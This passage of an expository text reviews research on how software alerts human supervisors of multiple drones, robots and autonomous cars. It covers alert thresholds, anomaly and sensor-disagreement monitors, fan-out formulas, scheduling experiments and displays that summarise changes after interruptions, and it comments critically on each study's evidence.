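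Some rules set thresholds for when information matters. By default, a unit has to be 30 seconds late or 150 metres out of position, though a plan that needs tight coordination can lower the time threshold to ten seconds. Other rules limit interruptions. After an alert, the software withholds similar alerts about the same unit for 90 seconds if it is hostile and 120 seconds if it is friendly. An alert more than 12 minutes old no longer counts as a reason to withhold a new one, since the commander may have forgotten it.

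The software had much better evidence about the battle than about how much an alert would disrupt the commander. It couldn't detect whether the commander was talking on the radio or studying a map, and had only the general pace of the operation and the history of its own alerts to go on. It treated every recent alert as something the commander knew, so if a commander missed a warning of friendly fire in the noise, the software would not repeat it for two minutes.

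### Two platoons within range of each other

Friendly platoons are often within weapons range of one another, so an alert every time would be useless. Army plans give each unit a boundary, and the software uses these boundaries to decide when closeness is dangerous. It sends no alert while both platoons are inside their own boundaries, because each is where the plan puts it.

In one simulated battle, A Company's assistant reported at 07:58 that the company's 2nd Platoon was about a kilometre off its route. By 08:05 the platoon had crossed its boundary and was close to a platoon from B Company. The assistants for A Company and the battalion each sent a flash alert naming both platoons, so that the commanders could act quickly. The assistants would not have sent an alert if the platoons had been just as close but both inside their boundaries.

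This rule can also withhold a needed alert, for example when two platoons are both inside their boundaries but one faces the wrong way and mistakes the other for the enemy. Wilkins and colleagues left that case for future work.

The robot version applied a similar idea when a robot chasing an intruder lost sight of it. The robot's control software received an alert at once so it could start searching. The person received one only if the robot failed to find the intruder within a set time. Drone 3's silent detour round the smoke looks similar, except that no rule set when to tell the supervisor about it.

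### What "fewer than 10 per cent" measures

Wilkins and colleagues tested the Army version on a 13.5-hour scenario and simulated the last 90 minutes in detail. During that time, the battalion's assistant sent 73 alerts, about one every 74 seconds. A Company's assistant sent 36, and a platoon's sent seven. The software issued each alert within two seconds of receiving the relevant report, faster than the five seconds its users had asked for.

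SRI's staff and the military experts judged fewer than 10 per cent of the alerts, and none of the flash alerts, too unimportant to send. Wilkins and colleagues contrast this with a children's intensive care unit where 86 per cent of alarms were false. The measures aren't quite the same, because a true alert may still not be worth the interruption. The experts had also helped develop the rules for valuing alerts, so they were likely to agree with the results.

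The figure covers only alerts that the software sent, so it leaves out situations the software missed. If the software sent 78 alerts and the experts wanted 71 of them, the unwanted share would be 9 per cent whether the battle contained 71 situations worth reporting or 140. To count the misses, somebody who hadn't seen the alerts would have to go through the battle and list every situation that deserved one. Wilkins and colleagues write that "all important situations were alerted", but they give no such list or count. They say the same about the robots, again without a count.

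Wilkins and colleagues set the rules to send too many alerts rather than too few, which makes some misses less likely. But the software had templates for 37 mission types, including every type in the test scenarios, so the test provides little evidence of how it would cope with a plan outside its templates. The researchers also did not compare commanders with and without an assistant.

### Deviations that nobody listed

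The main objection to this kind of software is that it catches only the deviations its designers programmed it to look for. Wilkins and colleagues accept that their assistants are "limited by what has been modeled". The Army version checked times and places because those were the data it received. It didn't check whether casualties had made a mission impossible, so a platoon could lose half its soldiers and still appear to be on schedule.

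A reporting requirement for fires, like an added smoke detector or a scope mark on a map, works only if somebody anticipates the event.

More recent systems also filter by category and confidence. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search system in which a drone that makes a doubtful detection scans the area again. If its confidence stays low, it dismisses the detection; otherwise, it alerts the operator. This is a sensible way to treat a shape that might be a person, but it doesn't help with objects the detector hasn't learned to recognise.

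### Alerts for unfamiliar input

Anomaly monitors flag whatever differs from a description of what is normal, so designers don't have to list possible problems. For drone 3, a designer could train a model on video from ordinary flights and have it score each new frame by how much it differs from that video. The software would alert the supervisor when the score passed a limit. Smoke might score highly even if nobody had thought of it, but so might a whale or glare on wet rock.

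Wilkins and colleagues considered an early version of this idea, Richard Doyle's 1995 method for measuring how far a sensor's behavior was from normal. They thought it would fit into their software but pointed out that the user would still have to work out what a strange reading meant for the plan.

Another kind of monitor checks for disagreement between sensors. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tried both kinds on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park. They put a poster of a car on a box in the road. The camera software classified it as a truck, but the lidar software detected no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The monitor compares only objects in the area the car could soon enter, because disagreements about distant objects would cause too many needless stops.

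In a second test, an actor lay in the road. The software had been trained to recognise pedestrians, but not in that position, so the anomaly monitor flagged the scene and the car stopped. The design also includes a control centre where a human operator gets an alert if the car can't resolve a problem by itself. Aslam and colleagues describe earlier work that compares a car's view of the road with data from connected cars and roadside sensors, and they regard this as a useful extra check when such data are available.

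The tests were demonstrations and produced no error rates, but they showed that retraining can remove a useful anomaly alert. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the software on the recording, it recognised the actor as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer flagged the scene. Recognising people who are lying down is an improvement, but a supervisor would still want an alert, because the person may need an ambulance.

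### Robot arms that request help when a task goes wrong

Error rates are available for ARMADA, a system that lets several robot arms work alone and calls a person when one seems to be failing. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, first had people demonstrate each task 50 times by remote control. When a robot later tries the task, an image model converts each camera picture into a list of numbers. The monitor then compares the robot's whole run so far with every demonstration, using optimal transport, a method that finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another:

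score = the smallest value, over all demonstrations, of Σ *μᵢⱼcᵢⱼ*

Here *cᵢⱼ* is the difference between picture *i* of the demonstration and picture *j* of the run, and *μᵢⱼ* is how much of picture *i* the method matches to picture *j*. A low score means the run closely resembles at least one demonstration. When a robot's score exceeds a limit based on the scores of successful runs, its request joins a queue and the next idle person takes over. The robot can first return to an earlier position while the person restores the scene, for instance by picking up spilled marbles.

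Yu and colleagues tested ARMADA on four tasks with real robots. In each round they used 30 runs to set the limit, then kept it fixed for 30 more. On two of the tasks they also compared ARMADA with methods that judge a robot from one moment at a time.

| | ARMADA | Distance from similar pictures | Uncertainty at one moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring marbles: failed runs caught | 98% | 87% | 43% |
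| Pouring marbles: false alarms in successful runs | 9% | 57% | 4% |
| Hanging a mug: failed runs caught | 78% | 71% | 36% |
| Hanging a mug: false alarms in successful runs | 18% | 68% | 8% |

Looking at the whole run helped because a robot can pass through a strange position and still finish the task. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95 per cent over the four tasks, where accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. The mug task scored only 80 per cent, so the other three would have to be close to perfect to reach that average. The figures in the table may therefore come from a separate set of runs.

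The share of failures caught may also overstate the system's performance, because any warning during a failed run counts, even a late one. In one example, the warning came well after the robot had started to fail. In another, the monitor raised a false alarm because the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug, which it then hung successfully. The monitor can't anticipate a failure, because the score rises only after the run has diverged from the demonstrations. A drone flying along a changing coast would be harder to monitor this way than an arm that repeats one task at a table.

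ARMADA also handles requests in the order they arrive. Unlike the Execution Assistants, it does not estimate what each alert is worth, so a robot about to tip over a cup could wait behind one that is only slow.

### Whether an unfamiliar scene is worth an interruption

A high anomaly score doesn't necessarily mean that the software has made a mistake. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with software that maps nearby lanes from a car's cameras. Anomaly scores, which measure how unfamiliar a frame is, ranked a frame with a large error above one without 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Monitors trained on examples of errors did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. But to train them, Advani and colleagues first had to define an error, as lanes that were more than half a metre out on average,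 and anomaly monitors were supposed to make that step unnecessary.

A strict limit on false alarms can also leave most anomalies undetected. The vehicle monitor in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) caught 23 per cent of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 53 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent.

Even an accurate alarm may not be worth acting on. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the value of an alert. They saved the state of simulated robot arms at regular intervals, then returned to those states and tried different responses. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a saved state from which the robot would probably have succeeded if it had continued. Adding a fixed recovery movement raised this to 34. In the remaining 32, neither response was likely to work, though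 stopping early could still save time.

One monitor raised an alarm when an arm had barely moved for a while. It caught 88 per cent of failures, but on average only after more than half the allowed time had passed. It also interrupted 7 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. At those rates, about 14 of every 100 attempts would fail, and the monitor would interrupt six that would have succeeded. Under the assumed costs, stopping the failures early would save the equivalent of about one reset, but the needless interruptions would waste the equivalent of nearly eight, so it would be better to ignore the monitor.

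Under the same assumptions, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. This limit doesn't apply directly to vehicles. All the failures in the experiment were robots that ran out of time, so an early alarm saved only the time remaining. An alarm that prevents a collision is far more valuable, and a supervisor can dismiss a false alarm after glancing at a video, without restarting the vehicle's trip.

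### Familiar scenes whose meaning has changed

If the search drones had patrolled the islands all summer, their training video would contain plenty of campsite smoke. An anomaly monitor would classify another plume as normal, and the drones' sensors would give consistent readings of it. But today a crew is missing, so the smoke may be a signal. A more sensitive measure of unfamiliarity wouldn't help, because the smoke would look the same as it did all summer.

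Similar problems occur on roads. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, collected examples such as a stop sign printed on a billboard and a fire hose full of water lying across a lane instead of coiled on a fire engine. They based 42 of their 112 scenarios on real incidents, including one in which a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin.

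Their monitor uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. Given the start of a video, the model outputs whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor compares this output with what the car did, so it can flag a car that brakes for the billboard or drives over the hose, even if each object looks ordinary.

In 235 computer-generated videos, the monitor caught 77 per cent of the wrong responses and raised false alarms for 12 per cent of the right ones. A variant with hand-marked decision times caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the errors a supervisor most needs to hear about. This variant typically took 47 seconds to analyse a video, too long for a warning on the road. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a similar model that would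 check the scene once or twice a second and hand over to a fail-safe system if it detected a problem with high confidence.

For search drones, the missing context is often a description of the person they are looking for. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025), Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues give this description to a language model, which assesses each clue a drone finds. The drone can then ignore the clue, change its search, ask the other drones for help or leave the decision to a human operator. A backpack near a trail is an important clue if it matches the missing hiker's, but less important if the drones are looking for a small child with a different one.

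The software combines the clue's relevance with its confidence about what the object is and what it implies to adjust the probability of each search strategy. Suppose it starts with five equally likely strategies, weights relevance and confidence equally, and is certain the object is a backpack. In the hiker's case, the probability that searching the trails is best would rise from 20 to 31 per cent. In the child's case, where the scores for relevance and implications are low, it would still rise to 24 per cent if the software went ahead with the update, because certainty about the backpack raises the combined score.

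The language model can also be inconsistent. Cleland-Huang and colleagues asked it twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to a search for a cyclist on a red one, and got one yes and one no. The model assesses only clues that the drone's vision software has already picked out, so it would never get the chance to assess smoke that the software ignored.

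## Experiments on which vehicle the supervisor should attend to next

When several vehicles need help at once, the supervisor must still choose which to help first, even if there is an alert for each one. Between about 2005 and 2011, Mary Cummings and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this choice in simulations. They built on earlier work on how many vehicles one person can supervise, since the order matters only when some vehicles have to wait.

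### Fan-out and the time vehicles spend waiting

In the early 2000s, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can leave it alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then attend to the robot to restore acceptable performance. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* used measures like these to estimate how many robots one person can operate.

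Suppose a search drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. The drone goes through a ten-minute cycle, and the supervisor is busy with it for only one minute of each cycle. In the other nine minutes the supervisor can help nine more drones, so the fan-out is ten. With *N* for neglect time and *I* for interaction time:

fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I* = *N* / *I* + 1

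Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out what this leaves out. The formula holds only if drones ask for help one at a time and get it at once, and if the supervisor is never idle while a drone needs help and always picks the right one. Real supervisors keep drones waiting in three ways:

- A drone waits during the interaction, while the supervisor works out what is wrong and enters a new route.
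- It waits in a queue, while the supervisor helps another drone.
- It waits because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help.

Interaction time already includes the wait during the interaction. If *Q* is the time in the queue and *A* is the time before the supervisor notices, the formula becomes:

fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *Q* + *A*) + 1

Modest delays make a large difference, as these invented figures show.

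| | No waiting | Queue only | Queue and unnoticed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 9 min | 9 min | 9 min |
| Interaction time | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Time in the queue | 0 | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Time before the supervisor notices | 0 | 0 | 1.5 min |
| Fan-out | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The revised formula is still crude. It counts some time twice, because the seconds drone 2 spends in the queue while the supervisor helps drone 1 are already included in drone 1's interaction time. Queues also grow as drones join the team, so a wait measured with four drones is a poor guide to the wait with ten. Cummings and her co-author Paul Mitchell offered the formula as a cautious upper limit on how many vehicles one person could control, not as a forecast.

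A less obvious weakness of neglect time is that it depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If a designer judges search drones by how much water they cover, drone 3 performs perfectly even as it flies past the smoke. Its neglect time looks long, so the formula gives the supervisor more drones to watch.

### Four drones and four schedule displays

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) measured the waits in an experiment with 12 people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves and had to reach their targets within set times. The supervisor rerouted them around new threats and answered questions from a commander. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unplanned events and one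 with 13.

The experiment compared four ways of showing the schedule, with three people assigned to each.

| Display | What it gave the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times, with the next expected action for each drone |
| Passive | The same information as a colour-coded timeline, up to 15 minutes ahead |
| Active | The timeline, with highlights on periods when several drones would need the supervisor at once, and suggestions for moving a target's time |
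| Super-active | The timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the supervisor vetoed it within 30 seconds |

The super-active display is a form of management by exception. With the other three, the supervisor had to give each command to arm and fire.

Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds during interactions and 35 seconds in queues. They accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the calmer session and 72 per cent in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the display. The fall was smallest for the super-active display, so automating the commands only partly solved the problem.

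In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) could not observe lost awareness directly, so they reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, screenshots and notes. If the supervisor was working on the waiting drone, they classified the wait as interaction. If the supervisor was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one promptly afterwards, they classified it as a queue. They generally attributed all other waits to lost awareness. This probably included waits where the supervisor knew that a drone needed help and decided to leave it.

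Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe one overloaded participant who concentrated on two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, missed six targets and left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following its plan. Ignoring some of the drones worked better, although the waits it caused could look like lost awareness in the records.

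Sessions with more unnoticed waiting also had much lower scores, with a correlation of −0.89. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds to the waiting time.

### How the active display made things worse

In the calmer session, people did about equally well with every display. In the busier one, the three people with the active display scored worst, below even those who had only a table. Mitchell and colleagues found a statistically significant difference only between the active and super-active groups. With three people in each group, one poor performer could change the result a lot, so what the participants did is more informative than their scores.

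The active display highlighted future bottlenecks and suggested asking headquarters to delay a target. Its users asked for delays more often than anyone else. Each request took time, and delaying one target could create a new bottleneck later. According to Cummings and Mitchell, people became fixated on perfecting the schedule for all four drones while some needed help immediately. Under pressure they also treated all predicted bottlenecks as equally likely, although the software's predictions for 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable than those for the next five.

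The trend displays that Smallman and Cook designed for spotting problems early could have the same effect, because a supervisor who is studying a problem that might arise in ten minutes can't also study one that a drone has now. Fading the less certain predictions might help, as might hiding bottlenecks predicted for much later whenever a drone needs attention now, but this experiment tested neither.

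The super-active display had a different drawback. During each session, headquarters removed some targets from the plan and announced this in a message window with a sound. If the supervisor did not act on the message, the drones could still attack those targets. Participants mistakenly destroyed eight of these targets, seven of them in the busier session. These mistakes were more common with the manual and super-active displays, though the differences between displays were not statistically significant. People with the super-active display had the best grasp of what was currently happening, but Cummings and Mitchell suspect that they trusted the software too much to check its targets against the messages. The software was carrying out a plan that was no longer correct, as it was with the no-fly zone ahead of drone 4.

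### A model that chose the next robot

The active display gave people advice about the schedule but left them to decide which drone to help. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) instead computed which robot the person should attend to at each moment.

The simulated robots collected objects from a building whose layout was unknown at the start. The person sent each robot to an object, helped it pick the object up, and guided it out if necessary. To help with a pickup, the person had to find a named city on a map of the United States. This task stood in for searching through camera images. After eight minutes, the team scored a point for every object collected and lost a point for every robot still inside.

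In an initial study, 16 people worked with two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, people sent too many robots into the building and then spent the last minute trying to get them out. They could have left two robots unused, but only three people did anything like this. The display already flagged robots that needed a destination, needed help with an object or risked being left behind. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, judged these alerts insufficient because people still made serious mistakes about which robot to help.

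The model used recordings of these sessions to estimate four things:

1. how a robot's state changes while a person works with it
2. how its state changes while the person neglects it
3. how long the person takes to choose the next robot
4. which robot the person chooses

A simulation built from these estimates could replay the mission many times. The researchers kept the first three estimates fixed, replaced the fourth with a different rule for choosing robots, and used the simulation to predict the score.

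To keep the number of rules manageable, they put every robot into one of five states, such as waiting for a destination, ready to pick up an object or making good progress. Each rule ranked these states separately for each of the mission's eight minutes. Robots making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible rankings for each minute and about 110 billion possible rules. They searched for a good rule with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies or recombines others.

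Parts of the winning rule made sense. It gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes, and in the middle of the mission it favoured tasks that robots couldn't do alone. But it also put rerouting first in the opening minute, and Crandall and colleagues could see no clear reason for this. The simulation predicted that following the rule with eight robots would raise the score by nearly three points.

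### Advice compared with orders

A second study tested the rule on 12 new people, each of whom supervised eight robots in three modes. In Manual mode, they chose robots without advice from a list. In Guided mode, the list highlighted recommended robots in orange, but people could ignore the recommendations. In Auto mode, they pressed "Next" and the computer chose a robot, which they could reject by unticking a box.

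Auto mode did not produce the predicted gain. Its average scores were slightly lower than those of the other two modes, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Two small changes in timing had made the predictions inaccurate. A computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for finding a city from 20 seconds to 15. People also took about 1.6 seconds longer over each robot in Auto mode than in Manual mode. Crandall and colleagues think this was because the computer had moved them to a robot whose situation they had not been following. When the researchers entered the observed times into the model, its predictions matched the results.

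The extra 1.6 seconds exposed a basic problem with the method. The model treated choosing a robot and working with it as independent steps. In practice, people learned something about a robot's situation while deciding whether to pick it. Auto mode made that decision for them, which participants rated as less work, but it also took away some of their preparation.

People in Guided mode picked a recommended robot about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in Manual mode, where they saw no recommendations. Eight of the 12 participants liked Guided mode best, and eight liked Auto mode least. Several said the highlights drew their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed, but three-quarters of participants did not think the recommendations were ideal or important.

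Crandall and colleagues concluded that predictions should "guide rather than dictate" where people put their attention, because any model will sometimes be wrong and the person must be free to override it. The argument is sound, but people scored no better in Guided mode than in Manual, so the scores don't support guidance over no guidance. The evidence for guidance is that most people preferred it and that wrong advice is easier to ignore than a wrong assignment.

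*Attune* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that records where people look while they supervise several robots and helps them explain why their gaze moved. Gaze patterns varied from person to person, so a rule computed from average behavior may suit some supervisors badly. The 2011 model also predicted that people who were much faster or slower than average at finding cities should follow a different rule.

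### A robot making good progress

For the search drones, the model's list of states matters more than the length of an interaction. The model classified each robot only by which of five states it was in. Drone 3, flying its strip on time past a column of smoke, would have been "making good progress" and would have come last in every ranking. In Auto mode, the computer would have sent the supervisor to any drone with a routine problem first. More accurate timings would not have changed this, because the model had no state for a robot that was doing its task well while passing something important.

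*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on what people can add to incomplete plans made by software. Four simulated vehicles searched for moving targets. Their software planned efficient paths but looked only four waypoints ahead, so it could neglect distant areas. The experiment compared people who reviewed the plans, and changed about 30 per cent of them, with one operator who accepted every plan and added nothing. The people who made changes found up to 50 per cent more targets. They were no better at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones, for which the software already had clear rules.

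The 50 per cent figure overstates how well human supervisors do, because the researchers used only the nine of 31 participants who had reviewed plans when prompted, as instructed, and had performed better than the rest. The result shows that a cooperative supervisor can fill gaps in a planner's search, but not how often an ordinary one would. Planners can also look much further ahead on today's computers, so this particular gap is probably smaller now.

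### Robots that decide when to ask

Researchers now often treat the supervisor's attention as a limited resource that several machines share, and design rules for when a machine should use it. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) proposes software for teams with several human helpers. The software estimates how well each person can solve each kind of robot failure, then assigns failures to the most capable person while spreading the work among the helpers.

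A robot can also learn whether asking for help is worthwhile. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied robots that explore tunnels and sometimes get stuck. The conventional alert they tested went out when a robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Their alternative was a policy that learned from 134 simulated missions to estimate how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would improve its performance. A stuck robot might therefore not ask for help if past help in similar places had achieved little. In simulation and with physical robots, the learned policy made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary alerts, and it helped novices without making experts perform worse.

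During training, the robot received a reward whenever it explored new ground. This reward suits a mapping mission. In a search for survivors, however, a robot that drove quickly past an injured person would still have received the reward, and would not have learned to ask for help.

### A price for the supervisor's attention

Both of these approaches look at one failure or one robot at a time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) considers all the waiting requests together. It concerns AI agents that do office work for one person, but the problem is much the same for vehicles. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. After asking, the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

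For a search drone, the missing information might be whether a dark shape on a beach is a boat. The drone could make another pass, ask the supervisor, or fly the rest of its strip. Wang and colleagues proved the counterintuitive result that having plenty left to do can be a reason to ask sooner. A drone with strips left to fly loses nothing by asking straight away, because it can work while it waits, whereas another pass would delay that work. A drone with nothing else to do may be better off making the pass first. How rarely vehicles ask is therefore a poor measure of how well they perform.

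They also proved that no score calculated separately for each vehicle can always put the requests in the best order. In their example, restated for drones, drone A is urgent, but another pass has a 75 per cent chance of settling its question. Drone B is less urgent and has only a 10 per cent chance. If only these two are waiting, the supervisor should answer A first. Drone C is less urgent still and can't settle its question alone. If C is waiting too, the supervisor should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed, because another pass will probably settle A's question in the meantime and leave the supervisor free for C.

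Finding the best order exactly becomes impractical as the number of vehicles grows. Wang and colleagues' approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, works as follows:

1. For each vehicle, calculate the expected cost of finishing its task if it had a supervisor to itself. The cost includes delay, searching, and the supervisor's time.
2. For each pair of vehicles, calculate the expected cost if those two shared a supervisor, and subtract the two separate costs. The difference is the price of sharing.
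3. List the possible plans for the next period: which vehicle asks, which one the supervisor answers, and what the others do.
4. For each plan, add its immediate cost to the estimated cost of what remains. The estimate is the sum of the separate costs and all the prices of sharing.
5. Carry out the cheapest plan, see what happens, and start again from step 3.

In a simple example of the loss from sharing a supervisor, two drones can do nothing until the supervisor answers. One drone loses 4 points for each period of delay, and the other loses 1. The supervisor is free half the time, so an answer takes two periods on average. The less urgent drone goes second and waits two extra periods, so the loss from sharing is 2 points.

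In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07 per cent of the best possible. Its cost was 18 per cent lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, and 29 per cent lower than that of searching once and then asking. Wang and colleagues also tried the policy with language-model agents that chose suppliers for a purchasing manager. When searching had a high cost, the policy saved 11 per cent with a manager available only a quarter of the time and nothing with one who was always available, compared with a policy that ignored the other agents' needs. That test used only ten sets of tasks per setting and the savings varied widely, though their average was close to what the model had predicted.

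### Vehicles that do not know they need help

Wang and colleagues' policy assumes that each agent knows what information it lacks, so an agent in their model never guesses and never finishes a task on a wrong assumption. Real vehicles sometimes act on wrong assumptions, as some Waymo cars did when they moved off past school buses, and they then have no question to put in the queue. Drone 3 likewise has no question when it passes the smoke. The policy would schedule the supervisor's time optimally among the drones that asked, but it would not account for the smoke that Drone 3 passed.

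The policy also assumes that the person's answers are always correct, but the remote assistant's "No" in Austin was wrong. And it leaves out delays like the 1.6 seconds that people in Crandall and colleagues' Auto mode lost on each robot the computer picked for them. A scheduler that moves the supervisor between drones every few seconds could seem efficient in theory while the supervisor struggled to work out what each one was doing.

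A designer could schedule checks on silent vehicles by adding a routine task, such as "look at drone 3's video", with its own penalty for delay. The scheduler would then compare the urgency of checking drone 3 with that of answering drone 1's question about a rock. To set the penalty, the designer would need to estimate how often a drone passes something important without reporting it, using recorded video of uneventful flights.

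## Displays that show what changed while the supervisor was away

A supervisor who spends two minutes on a possible boat spotted by drone 1 learns very little about the other three drones in that time. The map shows where each drone is now, but the supervisor has to work out what happened during those two minutes. Several research groups have tried to speed this up with displays that record changes and present them afterwards.

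### Losing track and catching up

In 2008 Mark St. John and Harvey Smallman, of the research company Pacific Science & Engineering in San Diego, divided the work of keeping and recovering situation awareness into four stages. As van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen summarise them in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (2018), they are:

1. **Noticing changes live.** Before the interruption, the supervisor watches for changes, such as drone 3's picture turning hazy.
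2. **Preparing for the interruption.** With a few seconds' warning, the supervisor can write down "drone 3, check the island". People are thought to lose more awareness when they have less time to prepare.
3. **Reorienting afterwards.** The supervisor has to remember what they were doing, which is harder after a long interruption or when the situation changes quickly.
4. **Finding what changed meanwhile.** The supervisor compares the present situation with the remembered one and works out what the differences mean.

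For someone supervising several vehicles these stages overlap, because attending to drone 1 is itself an interruption to watching the others.

People can miss changes even while watching a display live. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) cites an experiment on a military map in which people detected 79 per cent of changes in the icons' positions, but only 37 per cent when a window closed at the same time. Catching up later is harder still. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) points out that when many similar objects have moved, a returning supervisor first has to work out which is which. This is easy with four labelled drones but may be impossible with fifty aircraft.

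### The naval airspace experiments

St. John and Smallman tested several aids in a simplified version of naval air defence. Participants watched a map of the airspace around their own ship and reported any change that might make an aircraft more threatening. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) summarises the first experiment, from 2003, in which undergraduates sometimes had to leave the map for a minute of mental arithmetic. With a map that showed only the current situation, much like the Navy's own displays, they correctly identified 34 per cent of the critical changes. Their confidence that they could do the task fell by 26 per cent once they had tried it.

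A plain table of the changes improved performance. Adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not improve it further, probably because the circles all looked the same and cluttered the map. The best aid was CHEX ("Change History Explicit"), a table linked to the map. Selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft, and users could sort the entries by aircraft or by type of change. With 40 aircraft on the map, people identified changes 80 per cent faster with CHEX than with the map alone.

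The second experiment added instant replay, which many people expected to work well. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) gave each of 35 people one of five displays. Each person worked through three 15-minute scenarios with about 50 aircraft and an average of 36 changes to report. The screen went blank five times in each scenario, for either 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

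| Aid | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | People reported about 60% of changes |
| Replay | The period since the start of the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | About 60%, and more slowly |
| Replay with markers | The same replay, with a red triangle on each aircraft when it changed | Nearly 80% |
| Markers | A red triangle that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most wrong answers about what had changed |
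| CHEX | A table naming each change, linked to the map | 100%, with the fewest wrong answers |

People took an average of 23 seconds to report a change that had happened during an interruption when they had no aid, 32 seconds with replay and 10 seconds with CHEX. Replay was slower than no aid, though it didn't make people miss more changes. People still had to spot the changes themselves, now at 20 times normal speed, and they weren't watching current events while they watched the replay. Even without an interruption, people using the map alone missed 30 per cent of the changes that happened while it was in view, according to St. John and Smallman.

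CHEX's perfect score is somewhat inflated, because the software detected every change that the researchers counted as significant and its table effectively listed the answers. Smallman and St. John say that they studied only how to present changes, not how to detect them. A real system would list some trivial changes and omit some important ones. The comparison between CHEX and the markers is more informative, because both depended on the same perfect detection. People with markers knew which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how they had changed.

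Participants in the 2003 experiment greatly underestimated how much CHEX would help them. In the 2005 experiment, people with the basic replay tool used it 31 to 34 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and used it as often at the end as at the beginning. St. John and colleagues attribute this to "naïve realism", a misplaced faith in displays that look like the real scene. But the replay users may have relied on the tool because they had no other aid.

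### Timelines for drone supervisors

Replay might work better if users could jump to the important moments. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* with nine students, who each supervised four simulated drones. Six times in 35 minutes, each student went to another room for about two minutes to look up streets and buildings on an online map. Some students had an extra screen with a timeline of events, and could select an event to see the map as it was at that moment. Others could also replay a stretch of time at about ten times normal speed. A control group had only the ordinary displays, which included a list of past messages.

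In one of the situations, a threat area appeared on a drone's route while the student was away. A map of the current situation would show that the drone had to go around the area, but not that the area was moving south, which made it better to pass on the northern side. The student needed some record of what had happened during the interruption to learn that.

Students with either aid detected 90 per cent of the events that happened while they were away, compared with 75 per cent for those without an aid. They also tended to recover faster when the decision was complex, especially if they could jump between events without watching a replay. When the decision was simple, the aids tended to slow them down. With about three people per group, none of these differences is reliable. Several students found the timeline cluttered. They relied on its entries about threats and targets, and used the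 entries about the drones' status only to fill in the researchers' event report.

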